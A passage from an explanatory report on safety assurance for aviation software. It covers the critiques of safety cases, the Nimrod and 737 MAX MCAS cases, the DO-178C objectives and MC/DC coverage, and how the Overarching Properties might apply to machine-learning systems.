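There was little evidence in favour of the methods either. Most of their inventors gave an example in which the method produced a plausible answer. One team ran an experiment with 31 master's students, but apparently used the same data to tune the method and to test it. Another asked 21 safety experts whether its approach would make assessments more accurate. Thirteen agreed and eight were neutral, but opinions given after a presentation do not measure accuracy. Graydon and Holloway concluded that, without further validation of these methods, nobody should recommend them as part of the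 basis for approving a critical system.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their new method avoids these failures. They are right about the incomplete list, since multiplying 90% by 0.1% gives only 0.09%. They concede that their formulas are also not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many, but argue that reviewers check the logic first, would refuse to call that subclaim true, and would stop there. The protection therefore comes mainly from the reviewers. This is consistent with their March 2026 version, which keeps logical review and the search for defeaters as the main criteria and recommends the calculation as an additional tool, for example to compare the cost of more evidence with the confidence it would bring. Bloomfield and Rushby support the method with derivations and worked examples, whereas Graydon and Holloway had asked for controlled experiments or historical studies.

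### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod case

Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret information as supporting what one already believes. Writing a safety case seems to encourage this bias, since the author's task is to show that the system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as probably the best-known critic on this point. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that it may be impossible to produce a safety case free of the bias.

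Critics often cite the loss of the Royal Air Force aircraft Nimrod XV230 in Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry, *The Nimrod Review*. The Nimrod fleet had a safety case, but it missed the key dangers. The safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to passages from the Review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. The contractor, BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

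Both premises of the hazard argument had therefore failed. The list missed the main dangers, and the developers had not shown that they controlled the hazards on it. A non-expert could have found the second failure, because the word "Open" was in the record. In Part 2's terms, large branches of the argument were undeveloped. The Review blamed a widespread belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, which turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that the task was to demonstrate safety from historical documents, and that nobody had the job of looking for gaps. Haddon-Cave (2017) called the result "paper safety" and recalled the Review's proposal to rename safety cases "Risk Cases".

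Nimrod is strong evidence that a safety case can fail in the way Leveson describes, but weaker evidence that safety cases cause the problem. People believed the aircraft was safe before anyone started the case, and they might have filled in a checklist just as carelessly. Ladkin (2014) made a similar point in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. After another member relayed Leveson's worry that regulators adopt the mindset of whoever presents the evidence, Ladkin asked why the engineers who assess civil aircraft do not then suffer from the same bias. A contributor to another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew of companies that submit the same material for the same equipment under both regimes, and had seen no systematic bias among the assessors. These are the impressions of experienced people, but assessors who share a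 bias may find it hard to notice.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the bias is a natural concern and try to counter it within the method. Outside reviewers are a good defence, but they usually arrive late, so the developers have to search for defeaters from the start. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest that a second team write a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false. This is easier than supporting the claim, because one strong defeater is enough for a countercase.

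### Whether assurance cases work

Little evidence exists that could settle the dispute. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, judge the evidence for the value of safety cases to be poor. All three work at York, which has promoted safety cases since the 1990s, and Hawkins is the first author of AMLAS, so they had little reason to understate the evidence. They reject some criticisms, such as the complaint that developers only write safety cases at the end of a project, but they take confirmation bias seriously. The main review they found, by Rinehart, relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. It extracted seven claims about assurance cases, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and offer an efficient route to certification. Habli and colleagues consider these claims too coarse to study easily. Reports of successful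 projects help little because the systems differ too widely for anyone to say what would have happened without the safety case.

Better studies would be difficult because companies seldom publish their safety cases or share data, and research of this kind is slow and attracts little funding. Most other safety activities also lack good evidence that they work. Habli and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare safety cases with alternatives, such as detailed compliance standards, and to test several theories of how a safety case changes what engineers do. They argue that some of those theories should be negative, since a safety case always costs money that a project could have spent on other safety work.

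## How DO-178C breaks software assurance into objectives

DO-178C is a leading example of the detailed compliance standards that Habli and colleagues want researchers to compare with safety cases. Its committee broke software assurance into a single set of 71 objectives for all airborne software. The software's design assurance level, graded from A (most severe failure effect) to E (no safety effect), determines which objectives apply.

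### Objectives, activities and life cycle data

An objective is a result that the applicant must show. An activity is a task that can achieve the result, and life cycle data are the plans, requirements, code and records that the activities produce.

One objective is that the high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, comply with the system requirements. To check this, a team might hold a review in which an engineer compares the two documents line by line. The review is the activity, and the completed checklist and list of problems it produces are life cycle data. If the engineer overlooks a contradiction between the documents, the team has performed and recorded the activity but has not met the objective.

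The applicant chooses the order of the work. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, note that waterfall, agile and model-based development can all satisfy the development objectives. Whatever the order, the team has to keep trace links in both directions between requirements at every level, source code and test data.

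### From a system requirement to code in the aircraft

Other engineers do much of the work before DO-178C applies. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes these earlier steps. Engineers specify the aircraft's functions and assign them to systems, while a safety assessment grades the possible failures. They then allocate the resulting requirements to software items, which DO-178C covers, and electronic hardware items, which DO-254 covers.

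Consider a warning for pilots who come in to land without having prepared the aircraft. The following example is invented and much simpler than a real warning system:

| Item | Content | Traces up to |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement S1 | On approach, warn the crew when the aircraft is below 500 feet and not configured for landing | Aircraft function |
| High-level requirement H1 | In approach mode, turn the warning on whenever the height is below 500 feet and the landing gear is not locked down, the flaps are not in the landing position, or both | S1 |
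| High-level requirement H2 | If the altimeter reports that a reading is invalid, use the last valid reading for up to 2 seconds | None |
| Low-level requirement L1 | Every 100 milliseconds, set LOW to true if the altimeter value is less than 4,000 (one unit is 0.125 feet), and otherwise to false | H1 |
| Low-level requirement L2 | Set WARN to true if LOW is true and GEAR_NOT_DOWN or FLAPS_NOT_SET is true, or both are; otherwise set it to false | H1 |
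| Source code C1 | `warn = low && (gear_not_down \|\| flaps_not_set);` | L2 |

Going from S1 to H1 takes judgement, because S1 does not define "configured for landing". H1 interprets it as gear and flaps. If the aircraft also needs its speed brakes retracted, H1 does not comply with S1, and everything built on H1 will have the same gap. Besides compliance, reviewers check that the high-level requirements are accurate and consistent. If another requirement silenced all audio warnings below 600 feet, it would contradict H1. The requirements must also be verifiable, so they need wording such as "below 500 feet" instead of "dangerously low". The remaining objectives at this step are that the requirements suit the computer that will run the software, conform to the project's own writing standards, trace to the system requirements and use accurate algorithms.

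A trace link from H1 to S1 records only that somebody connected the two. It does not show that H1 satisfies S1, so DO-178C makes compliance a separate objective. Engineers can still follow the links down to find system requirements that nobody has implemented, or up to find software behaviour that nobody asked for.

Next, the designers produce a software architecture and low-level requirements. The architecture divides the software into components and defines the data and control that pass between them. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them without further information. Reviewers repeat the checks they made on the high-level requirements, with H1 now as the parent. A reviewer of L1 would confirm that 4,000 units of 0.125 feet make 500 feet. If the altimeter's unit were 0.25 feet, a programmer who followed L1 exactly would write software that starts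 warning at 1,000 feet.

The architecture has its own objectives, such as compatibility with the high-level requirements. Another objective applies to projects that use partitioning to keep components separate. They have to confirm that a fault in one component cannot corrupt another, which is particularly important if a cabin entertainment program shares a computer with the landing warning.

Source code must comply with both the low-level requirements and the architecture. C1 could calculate the right value and still violate the architecture by reading the gear sensors directly instead of through the component that filters their signals. Reviewers and analysis tools also look for defects that the requirements don't cover, including arithmetic overflow, variables used before they have a value, and code that takes too long to run.

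Finally, a compiler and linker turn the source code into binary instructions, called executable object code. Engineers check that this integration is complete and correct, for instance that no two components occupy the same memory. They then test the executable object code against both levels of requirements, because the aircraft's computer runs this code and not the source code that people reviewed. It must do what the requirements specify, respond acceptably to abnormal inputs and work on the target computer.

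### Derived requirements

H2 has no parent requirement, because S1 does not say what the software should do when the altimeter briefly loses its signal. The software team had to decide this themselves, and they recorded their decision as H2. DO-178C calls H2 a derived requirement, meaning one that does not trace directly to a higher-level requirement or that specifies behaviour beyond it. The term is confusing because in ordinary English a derived requirement would be one deduced from its parent.

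Dmitriev and colleagues' list of development objectives includes one for derived high-level requirements and one for derived low-level requirements. Under each, the team defines the derived requirements and provides them to the system processes, including the safety assessment. The safety engineers analysed the system before H2 existed, so their analysis may not hold once the software behaves as H2 specifies.

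An aircraft descending at 900 feet per minute loses 30 feet in 2 seconds. If the signal drops out just above 500 feet, the warning could start as low as about 470 feet. The safety engineers might accept that but worry more about what happens after the 2 seconds, which H2 does not cover. If the software then stays silent, the crew could take that to mean the aircraft is ready to land. The safety engineers could ask for a "warning unavailable" light, which would be a new system requirement and would pass down the same chain.

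All this depends on the software team labelling H2 correctly. An engineer could plausibly link H2 to S1, since both concern the same warning, and then no one would send H2 to the safety assessment. The link would look normal in a traceability table, so a reviewer would have to read both requirements to notice that H2 specifies something S1 does not require.

### The Annex A tables and independent verification

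Annex A of DO-178C lists the objectives in ten tables. For each objective, it shows the levels at which the objective applies, the activities that can achieve it and the data that record the result.

| Table | Subject | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A-1 | Planning, including the standards that the project will follow | 7 |
| A-2 | Development of requirements, architecture and code | 7 |
| A-3 | Verification of high-level requirements | 7 |
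| A-4 | Verification of architecture and low-level requirements | 13 |
| A-5 | Verification of source code and integration | 9 |
| A-6 | Testing of executable object code | 5 |
| A-7 | Verification of the testing, including its coverage | 9 |
| A-8 | Configuration management: versions, changes and problem reports | 6 |
| A-9 | Quality assurance: whether the team followed its plans and standards | 5 |
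| A-10 | Liaison with the certification authority | 3 |

Of DO-178C's 71 objectives, 43 are about checking (Tables A-3 to A-7) and only seven are about producing the software. The objectives in Table A-7 are for checking the verification itself. They include correct test procedures, correct test results with every discrepancy explained, and adequate coverage of the requirements and code.

Annex A also marks the objectives that require independence, which means that someone other than the developer of an item must verify it. That person can work for the same company, and a suitable tool can do the verification instead. For example, verifying that high-level requirements comply with system requirements requires independence at Levels A and B but not at C or D. In quality assurance, independence also includes the authority to ensure that the team corrects its errors.

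The landing warning shows why independence matters. A programmer who reads "below 500 feet" as "500 feet or below" will write code that sounds the warning at exactly 500 feet. If the same programmer writes the test, it will probably require a warning at 500 feet, and the code will pass. Where independence applies to tests of low-level requirements, the person who wrote the code from those requirements therefore cannot write the test cases. Two people can still misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, especially if they work side by side.

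### Testing from requirements

DO-178C requires engineers to write test cases from the requirements. An engineer who writes tests from the code instead tends to confirm what the code already does, so the tests can miss places where it doesn't meet the requirements.

The normal-range tests for H1 would include heights on both sides of the limit. With the gear up, an altimeter value of 3,999, which represents 499.875 feet, should trigger the warning, and a value of 4,000 should not. Robustness tests use abnormal conditions, such as an altimeter value outside the sensor's range or a signal that drops out repeatedly.

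The engineers then analyse coverage in two stages. First, they check that every requirement has tests and that those tests exercise it adequately. Second, they measure structural coverage by running the tests and recording which parts of the code's structure are exercised. This second stage checks the requirements and the tests as much as the code.

Suppose that no test executed a line in the landing warning that turns the sound off in maintenance mode. There are several possible explanations:

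- A requirement for silence during maintenance exists, but nobody tested it. The engineers add the missing test.
- Mechanics need the silence, but nobody wrote the requirement. The engineers write it, and because it is probably a derived requirement, they send it to the safety assessment.
- A programmer added the line to get some quiet in the laboratory and forgot about it. This is unintended function, and the team removes it.
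- The line belongs to a version of the software for another aircraft and is deliberately inactive in this one. The team has to show that it cannot run by accident.

An engineer could also write a test that switches on maintenance mode and checks that the warning stays silent, because that is what the code does. Coverage would rise to 100%, but nobody would have found out why the line was there. If it was the forgotten laboratory line, the aircraft would fly with a hidden way to disable the warning.

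Structural coverage cannot reveal missing code. If the developers forgot the speed brakes at the first step, the code would not mention them. The tests could then cover every line and every requirement, and the aircraft would still give no warning when the speed brakes were extended.

### Modified condition/decision coverage

DO-178C uses three measures of structural coverage and requires stricter ones at higher software levels. Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every statement at least once. C1 is a single statement, so one test is enough. Decision coverage requires every decision to evaluate to both true and false across the tests, so the expression in C1 needs two tests.

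Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) applies only at Level A and also considers conditions, the individual true-or-false parts of a decision. The tests must give each condition both values, show that it independently affects the decision's outcome, and exercise every entry and exit point of the program.

The expression in C1 has the form "A and (B or C)". A is true when the aircraft is below 500 feet, B when the gear is not locked down, and C when the flaps are not in the landing position. Three conditions have eight combinations of values, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

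| Test | A: below 500 feet | B: gear not down | C: flaps not set | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | True |
| FTF | False | True | False | False |
| TFF | True | False | False | False |
| TFT | True | False | True | True |

TTF and FTF differ only in A, and the warning changes from true to false, so A has an effect of its own. The corresponding pairs are TTF and TFF for B, and TFF and TFT for C.

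The extra tests can find faults that decision coverage misses. Suppose the programmer forgot the flaps and wrote "A and B". TTF and FTF would still achieve decision coverage and give the correct results, true and false. The four-test set would expose the mistake because it includes TFT, which would give false where H1 requires a warning.

The number of tests saved over exhaustive testing grows quickly with the number of conditions. LDRA, a supplier of testing tools, gives the minimum for *n* conditions as *n* + 1 tests, while exhaustive testing needs 2ⁿ. For six conditions, the minimum is 7 tests instead of 64.

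However, running fewer tests leaves gaps. If the programmer had mistakenly written "A and (exactly one of B and C)", all four tests would still give the right answers. Only the combination TTT, in which the aircraft is low with neither gear nor flaps set, would expose the fault. This is the most dangerous case, and the faulty software would give no warning. A careful engineer testing against the requirement would still include this combination, because H1 contains the words "or both", but 100% MC/DC does not require it.

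*A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst and Veerhusen) reports that many developers surveyed in the aviation software industry considered MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant. The survey recorded opinions, not measured costs, and the paper attributes some of the difficulty to a lack of published information. NASA published a longer guide, *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), for DO-178B, the previous version of the standard. It gives a five-step method for assessors to check a claim of MC/DC by hand, starting from a diagram of the logic in the source code.

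### The companion documents and formal proof

The three supplements to DO-178C add to, modify or delete parts of its core text, according to RTCA. A fourth companion document, DO-330, covers software tools and can also apply outside aviation software.

A tool needs qualification under DO-330 if it replaces, reduces or automates work that DO-178C requires and nobody checks its output. The amount of evidence required depends on what a faulty tool could do. A code generator faces stricter requirements than a coverage analyser because it could put an error into the aircraft's software, while the analyser could only fail to reveal one already there.

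DO-331 applies when engineers express requirements or designs as models, such as block diagrams from which a tool generates code. Dmitriev and colleagues point to its rule that the guidance on high-level requirements applies to the requirements from which engineers develop the model. This prevents a team from calling a diagram the requirement and verifying the code only against that diagram. DO-332 addresses risks particular to object-oriented programs. For example, a function may have several versions, and the program may select which one to call as it runs, so the tests have to account for every version it could select.

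DO-333 allows applicants to replace some reviews, analyses and tests with formal proof. A proof that C1 satisfies L2 would cover all eight combinations of A, B and C. An attempt to prove the "exactly one" version would fail at TTT. The applicant must justify the method and state its assumptions. Proof cannot replace all testing, because a proof about code relies on a description of the computer, and only tests on the real computer can show whether that description is right.

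If proofs replace tests for part of the code, the usual measures of structural coverage no longer make sense there, because there may be no test runs to measure. DO-333 instead requires the applicant to show that the proofs fully cover each requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that there is no unintended data flow or extraneous code. Completeness of the requirements is probably the hardest to show, for the same reason that nobody can prove a hazard list complete.

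### Whether a revision is under way

As of October 2026, RTCA and EUROCAE are updating documents around DO-178C but have not announced a revision of DO-178C itself. A joint committee, SC-240 at RTCA and WG-117 at EUROCAE, is responsible for the work. EUROCAE's *IR-EUR 493-25_WG-117-34* (2025) describes the committee's December 2025 report on which documents in the DO-178C family to update. RTCA's *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2026) lists the three documents as DO-330, DO-331 and DO-248C, which contains supporting information such as answers to frequently asked questions. RTCA's management committee accepted the report and unanimously approved the new work programme.

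EUROCAE's *Aviation Software Standards* gives target dates of June 2029 for the European equivalents of DO-330 and DO-248C, and June 2030 for that of DO-331. The FAA status report of June 2026 includes DO-254A, a revision of the hardware standard, but no DO-178D.

The same committee has been preparing DO-395, the supplement on off-the-shelf and open-source software. Off-the-shelf software is hard to assess under DO-178C because the buyer often lacks the requirements, reviews and trace links behind the program. RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 240 Aviation Software Standards* (2024) called for a first release for Levels C and D and a second that adds Levels A and B, with a target of June 2027 for the second. When a member asked about Levels A and B at the December 2025 meeting, the FAA's representative wanted to see the final product and how industry used it before taking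 a position.

The 2024 instructions also required the committee to avoid anything that would force changes on completed or current projects. In December 2004, RTCA and EUROCAE set up the committee that wrote DO-178C, and RTCA published it seven years later. The caution in the instructions and the time that revisions take suggest that DO-178C will remain in use for years.

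## The argument that DO-178C leaves unstated

An applicant can meet every applicable DO-178C objective without knowing why the committee chose it. The reasons matter when the applicant wants to replace an objective or builds a kind of software that the committee never considered.

One DO-178C objective is that high-level requirements comply with system requirements. An assessor checks only whether the applicant has achieved it. Restating the objective as a claim that supports a further claim, such as that the software is safe, lets a reviewer also ask whether the support is adequate and what else must be true for the further claim to hold.

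The MITRE Corporation once turned DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, into an assurance case by following it chapter by chapter. The top claim was that the developers had taken the DO-178B considerations into account, which could be true of dangerous software. Holloway and Graydon (2018) describe this attempt in *Explicate ’78* and report their own, carried out at NASA under an agreement with the FAA. They looked for the argument that would make meeting DO-178C's objectives a good reason to believe that software is acceptably safe.

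### Reconstructing the argument

Holloway and Graydon tried to reconstruct the argument that DO-178C implies, even if they could have written a better one. They used the document's own words where possible, did not guess at missing reasons, and evaluated the argument only after completing it. Activities such as reviews rarely appear in the argument, because DO-178C lets applicants propose alternatives to the activities it describes. The FAA's former chief scientist for software criticised the drafts in detail, and nobody at the public presentations expressed strong doubts that the reconstruction was faithful.

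At Level D, the least critical level that has any objectives, the top claim is "Software performs its intended function at acceptable level of safety for Level D". Two premises support it:

| Premise | Objectives that support it at Level D |
|---|---|
| The high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements given to the software | They comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and trace to the system requirements |
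| The executable object code is a satisfactory refinement of the high-level requirements | It complies with them, withstands abnormal inputs and suits the target computer; any partitioning holds; any separate files of parameter data are correct and complete |

Both premises are necessary, because perfect code cannot make up for a faulty high-level requirement.

The main argument is accompanied by a *confidence argument*, which concerns whether the evidence is good enough to rely on. For example, if a reviewer reports that the landing warning's requirement H1 complies with S1, the report supports the main argument, while the confidence argument covers whether the reviewer was reading the current version of S1. At Level D, the confidence argument has five premises: that planning, checking of the verification results, configuration management, quality assurance and liaison with the certification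 authority are each adequate.

Most of what the higher levels add belongs to the confidence argument. Level C introduces objectives for low-level requirements. Holloway and Graydon first put these objectives in the main argument but moved them to the confidence argument after further thought, and several DO-178C experts agreed. A pilot needs the warning to sound at the right time, and the low-level requirements L1 and L2 add nothing to that need, although programmers write the code from them. Checking them gives engineers more reason to believe that the code meets the pilot's need. All the differences between Levels B and A, including the requirement for MC/DC, are also matters of confidence.

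### Four premises

With its assumptions written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The system requirements given to the software are correct and include everything that the software must do for safety.
2. Each refinement of those requirements preserves them.
3. The executable object code satisfies the requirements.
4. The developers have added nothing harmful along the way.

Together, these support the conclusion that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety.

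Holloway and Graydon's main argument consists of the premises about refinement and code. DO-178C addresses harmful additions through its rules on derived requirements and structural coverage. The correctness of the system requirements is an assumption.

The argument depends heavily on that assumption. Holloway and Graydon stress that correct software is not necessarily safe, because a program can correctly implement a dangerous requirement. Inferring safety from correctness is justified here only because a separate safety process supplies the requirements and examines any that the software team adds. Holloway and Graydon remark that some critics of DO-178C seem unaware of this, and warn that DO-178C alone would not serve industries in which software developers write their own requirements. AMLAS similarly assumes that the safety requirements it receives from the system level are right.

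The separate process also assigns the software level. If safety engineers underestimate the effect of a failure, the software team can meet every objective for the assigned level, but that level will have too few objectives. Holloway and Graydon question whether the two processes can stay separate as software takes over more of an aircraft's functions.

### MCAS and the system requirements

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is a function in the flight control computer of the Boeing 737 MAX. It can push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS activated on two 737 MAX flights that crashed shortly after takeoff, one flown by Lion Air from Jakarta in October 2018 and the other by Ethiopian Airlines from Addis Ababa in March 2019.

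The FAA then convened a team from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) traces how the MCAS requirements changed. Boeing originally needed MCAS to meet handling rules at high speed, and Revision C contained only high-speed values. During flight tests, the company found the aircraft's behaviour near a stall unacceptable and added low-speed values in Revision D. The FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E.

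Boeing did not update the system safety assessment beyond Revision C. The reviewers found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after that revision. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it saw no need to reassess the function when it extended it to low speeds.

The change also made MCAS more powerful. According to Bellamy's (2019) summary of the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators, Boeing raised the maximum command to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement. Boeing rated unintended movement as "Major", reasoning that pilots could counter it with the trim controls and cutout switches. This rating prevented further analysis of the failure. The investigators listed nine contributing factors, including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing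 meets the air (Cranfield University, *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019).

Boeing also concluded that several false activations were no worse than one, because it assumed that the crew would return the aircraft to trim after each. The crews in the accidents did not act as Boeing had assumed. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor also has other effects in the cockpit, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not adequately considered how these might distract pilots from noticing the stabiliser. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) added that FAA guidance allowed such assumptions but did not clearly explain how to account for multiple alerts.

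These findings concern the requirements and the safety assessment. Engineers could have verified every line of code against Revision E, and the code would still have moved the stabiliser when a single faulty sensor triggered MCAS. The premises about refinement and code would have been true, but the premise about the system requirements would have been false. DO-178C's rule on derived requirements might not have helped either, because it requires software teams to report requirements that they add themselves, and the low-speed values came from flight tests.

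Boeing had agreed to follow ARP4754A, a guideline for developing aircraft systems that covers this earlier work. The reviewers found many instances where Boeing's process did not meet the guideline's objectives. Engineers recorded assumptions in "coordination sheets", separate from the requirements, with no obvious way to check that the assumptions stayed true as the design changed. The FAA at first kept approval of the MCAS safety documents for itself but later delegated it to Boeing staff authorised to act on its behalf. The reviewers believed FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

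An explicit assurance case could have placed the assumption about pilots beside the claim that depended on it, with Revision C named as the context. But somebody would still have had to reopen the case when Revision D arrived. The Nimrod had a safety case, yet nobody closed the hazards that were marked as open.

### Missing reasons

Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction required a *warrant* for each step, an explanation of why the premises are enough to establish the conclusion, but they usually could not find one. In the argument about high-level requirements at Level D, the warrant is only an assertion that showing compliance, accuracy, consistency and traceability is sufficient for Level D software. Neither DO-178C nor its supporting document DO-248C explains why showing these properties is sufficient, or why requirements have to be verifiable at Level C but not at Level D.

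The committee that wrote DO-178C tried to produce a comprehensive rationale. Its members generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed little on the reasons and even less on why each objective applied at particular levels. Holloway and Graydon suspect that this contributes to the differences applicants report between assessors. If an objective's purpose isn't written down, two assessors can reasonably disagree about how much evidence is enough.

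The reconstruction also revealed gaps in the objectives. DO-178C requires accurate requirements but does not define "accurate", so the reconstruction has to assume that the people involved have agreed on a meaning. DO-178C also lists completeness as a characteristic of good life cycle data, but no objective directly requires showing that the high-level or low-level requirements are complete. Assessors may therefore differ on whether to ask for this evidence.

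Despite these gaps, Holloway and Graydon consider the main arguments generally adequate in the abstract. They think judging the supporting arguments requires the details of an actual project, and they see some wisdom in the FAA's practice of approving software only for specific products.

### The Overarching Properties

The reconstruction also suggested that an approval method based entirely on assurance cases would be feasible. It contributed to the first draft of the Overarching Properties, three top-level claims that an international working group developed as a possible alternative to detailed objectives. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, gives the definitions. The landing warning could fail to have each property:

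| Property | What the applicant has to show | A failure in the landing warning |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The behaviour that the developers have defined is correct and complete, compared with the behaviour that people want | The requirements omit the speed brakes |
| Correctness | The implementation behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions | The code ignores the flaps |
| Innocuity | Any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect | A forgotten line silences the warning |

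Correctness covers both the refinement of requirements and the code. Innocuity covers harmful additions. Intent is the biggest change, because the applicant has to support what DO-178C assumes about the system requirements. For MCAS, Boeing would have had to defend the claim that pilots would re-trim after every false activation. Innocuity would not have exposed the problem, since Boeing wanted MCAS to push the nose down.

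Intent is also the hardest property to demonstrate. An engineer can compare code with a written requirement, but the behaviour that people want may not be written down anywhere, and pilots, airlines and regulators may want different things.

Early reactions were mixed. *Overarching Properties*, an account by the consultancy Patmos Engineering, describes confusion and concern at a 2016 FAA workshop, where participants worried about training, consistency, oversight, acceptance by other authorities and whether the approach would save money. Case studies and pilot projects followed. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) then explained how to write and judge the arguments. Joby Aviation, an aircraft developer, partly funded Wasson's work on the guide.

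Doubts about practicality have persisted. *From Skepticism to Understanding* defends the properties against five "misconceptions", including that they are too abstract to be practical and that they need to be compatible with checklist-based compliance. Showing that the properties are not too abstract does not show that assessors would apply them consistently. A useful trial would have several assessors judge the same argument independently, then compare their verdicts.

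### Applying the properties to machine learning

The FAA has sponsored work on using the Overarching Properties for machine learning, beginning with *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (2023). In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), Paul, Prince and colleagues, most of them at GE Aerospace, apply the approach to a system that uses ML to help align an aircraft with the runway. They assign it Level A, the most demanding level, and build arguments from explicit premises to identify safety risks and ways to reduce them.

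The system is a use case for evaluating and improving the approach. It can show that engineers are able to write such arguments for an ML system, and where writing them exposes risks. A team assessing its own method cannot determine whether a certification authority would accept the arguments for a passenger aircraft.

Unlike DO-178C's objectives, the properties do not mention low-level requirements or source code, so a trained network does not fail them for lacking either. Each property still raises a difficult question. For Intent, the developers have to define what counts as being lined up with a runway, including when snow covers half the markings. For Correctness, they have to show that the network behaves as defined on images it has never received.

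Innocuity may be the most awkward, because nobody can separate the weights that the defined behaviour requires from the rest. The developers would probably have to argue about the behaviour of the whole network instead, for example by showing that other parts of the aircraft limit the harm from any output the network could produce.

### Fixed objectives or explicit arguments

Fixed objectives let a company plan and price a project years ahead, and let an auditor compare each objective with a record. Regulators also have long experience with such objectives. In *Explicate ‘78*, an earlier paper from the same project, Holloway (2015) notes that compliance with DO-178B was the primary route to approval for commercial aircraft software for about two decades.

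Aviation software has a good safety record, but it is hard to tell how much of that is due to the objectives. Experienced engineers and the separate safety process may have contributed as much. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, point out that people know little about whether standards for safety-critical software "work", or even what that means. Rushby (2016) writes in workshop slides that we do not really know why DO-178B worked, which makes it difficult to predict how a changed environment, with more autonomous systems, will affect the results.

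Supporters of explicit arguments want the reasons in writing so that engineers can tell what a replacement method has to achieve. Written arguments have already been useful for this. Researchers at the University of York and QinetiQ, a British defence company, developed arguments to show that formal proof could provide evidence at least as convincing as testing. Their results were considered when DO-333 was being written.

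The disadvantage is that an explicit argument requires more judgement from its assessor. Checking an objective can also take judgement, and applicants already complain of inconsistency, but everyone works from the same list. The assessor of a new argument has to decide whether its premises are sufficient and guard against its authors' confirmation bias. The DO-178C committee could not agree on the reasons for its objectives, so assessors will probably disagree about unfamiliar arguments too.

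The Joint Authorities Technical Review's findings on MCAS give some support to both sides of the dispute. The review warned that complying with every applicable rule does not necessarily make a complex aircraft safe, which favours asking applicants for reasons to believe that it is. But it also recommended that the FAA ensure applicants follow best practice such as ARP4754A, which, like DO-178C, sets objectives.

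DO-333 suggests a way to combine the two approaches. Researchers argued about what formal proof could replace, and a committee then wrote objectives that every applicant could use. Assessors therefore don't have to judge the underlying argument on every project. The committee still needs to publish its reasons, or developers of the next new technology will again have to guess what each objective was for.

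## Levels of rigour and what testing can show about failure rates

The DO-178C committee agreed least on why each objective applied at particular levels. The principle behind the levels is that the worse the effect of a failure, the harder developers must look for mistakes. Aviation authorities also want worse failures to be rarer. Engineers often confuse these two demands, partly because both depend on the severity of the failure.

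### Integrity levels

Part 3 of ISO/IEC 15026 defines an integrity level as a degree of confidence that a system meets an "integrity level claim". This claim is a requirement on something that reduces risk, for example that a limiter stops an infusion pump's motor before the patient receives more than 105% of the programmed volume. Each level has its own integrity level requirements, which set out the work that justifies that degree of confidence. The standard notes that an integrity level is closely related to the likelihood that the claim is met but is not the same thing, and that the word "confidence" makes the concept subjective.

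Part 3 does not prescribe a set of levels. An organisation that defines one must specify the class of systems, their environment and the tolerable risk, and justify the link between each level and its requirements. Part 3 also allows levels only in areas with a substantial body of relevant experience, a condition that is difficult to meet for machine learning.

### From failure effects to design assurance levels

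In aviation, safety engineers start from failure conditions, which are the effects of failures or mistakes on the aircraft and the people in or near it. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts them into five classes by severity. Each class corresponds to a design assurance level (DAL), and the counts of objectives below come from Rapita Systems, a supplier of software verification tools:

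| Failure condition | Typical effect | DAL | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | A | 71 | 33 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | B | 69 | 21 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or significant extra work for the crew | C | 62 | 8 |
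| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slight extra work | D | 26 | 5 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | E | 0 | 0 |

The 71 objectives at Level A match the total in DO-178C's Annex A. The independence counts are less certain, because they come from a vendor's table and published counts differ slightly. The largest drop is between Levels C and D, where 36 objectives no longer apply, including those for low-level requirements.

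### How a monitor can lower the level of another part

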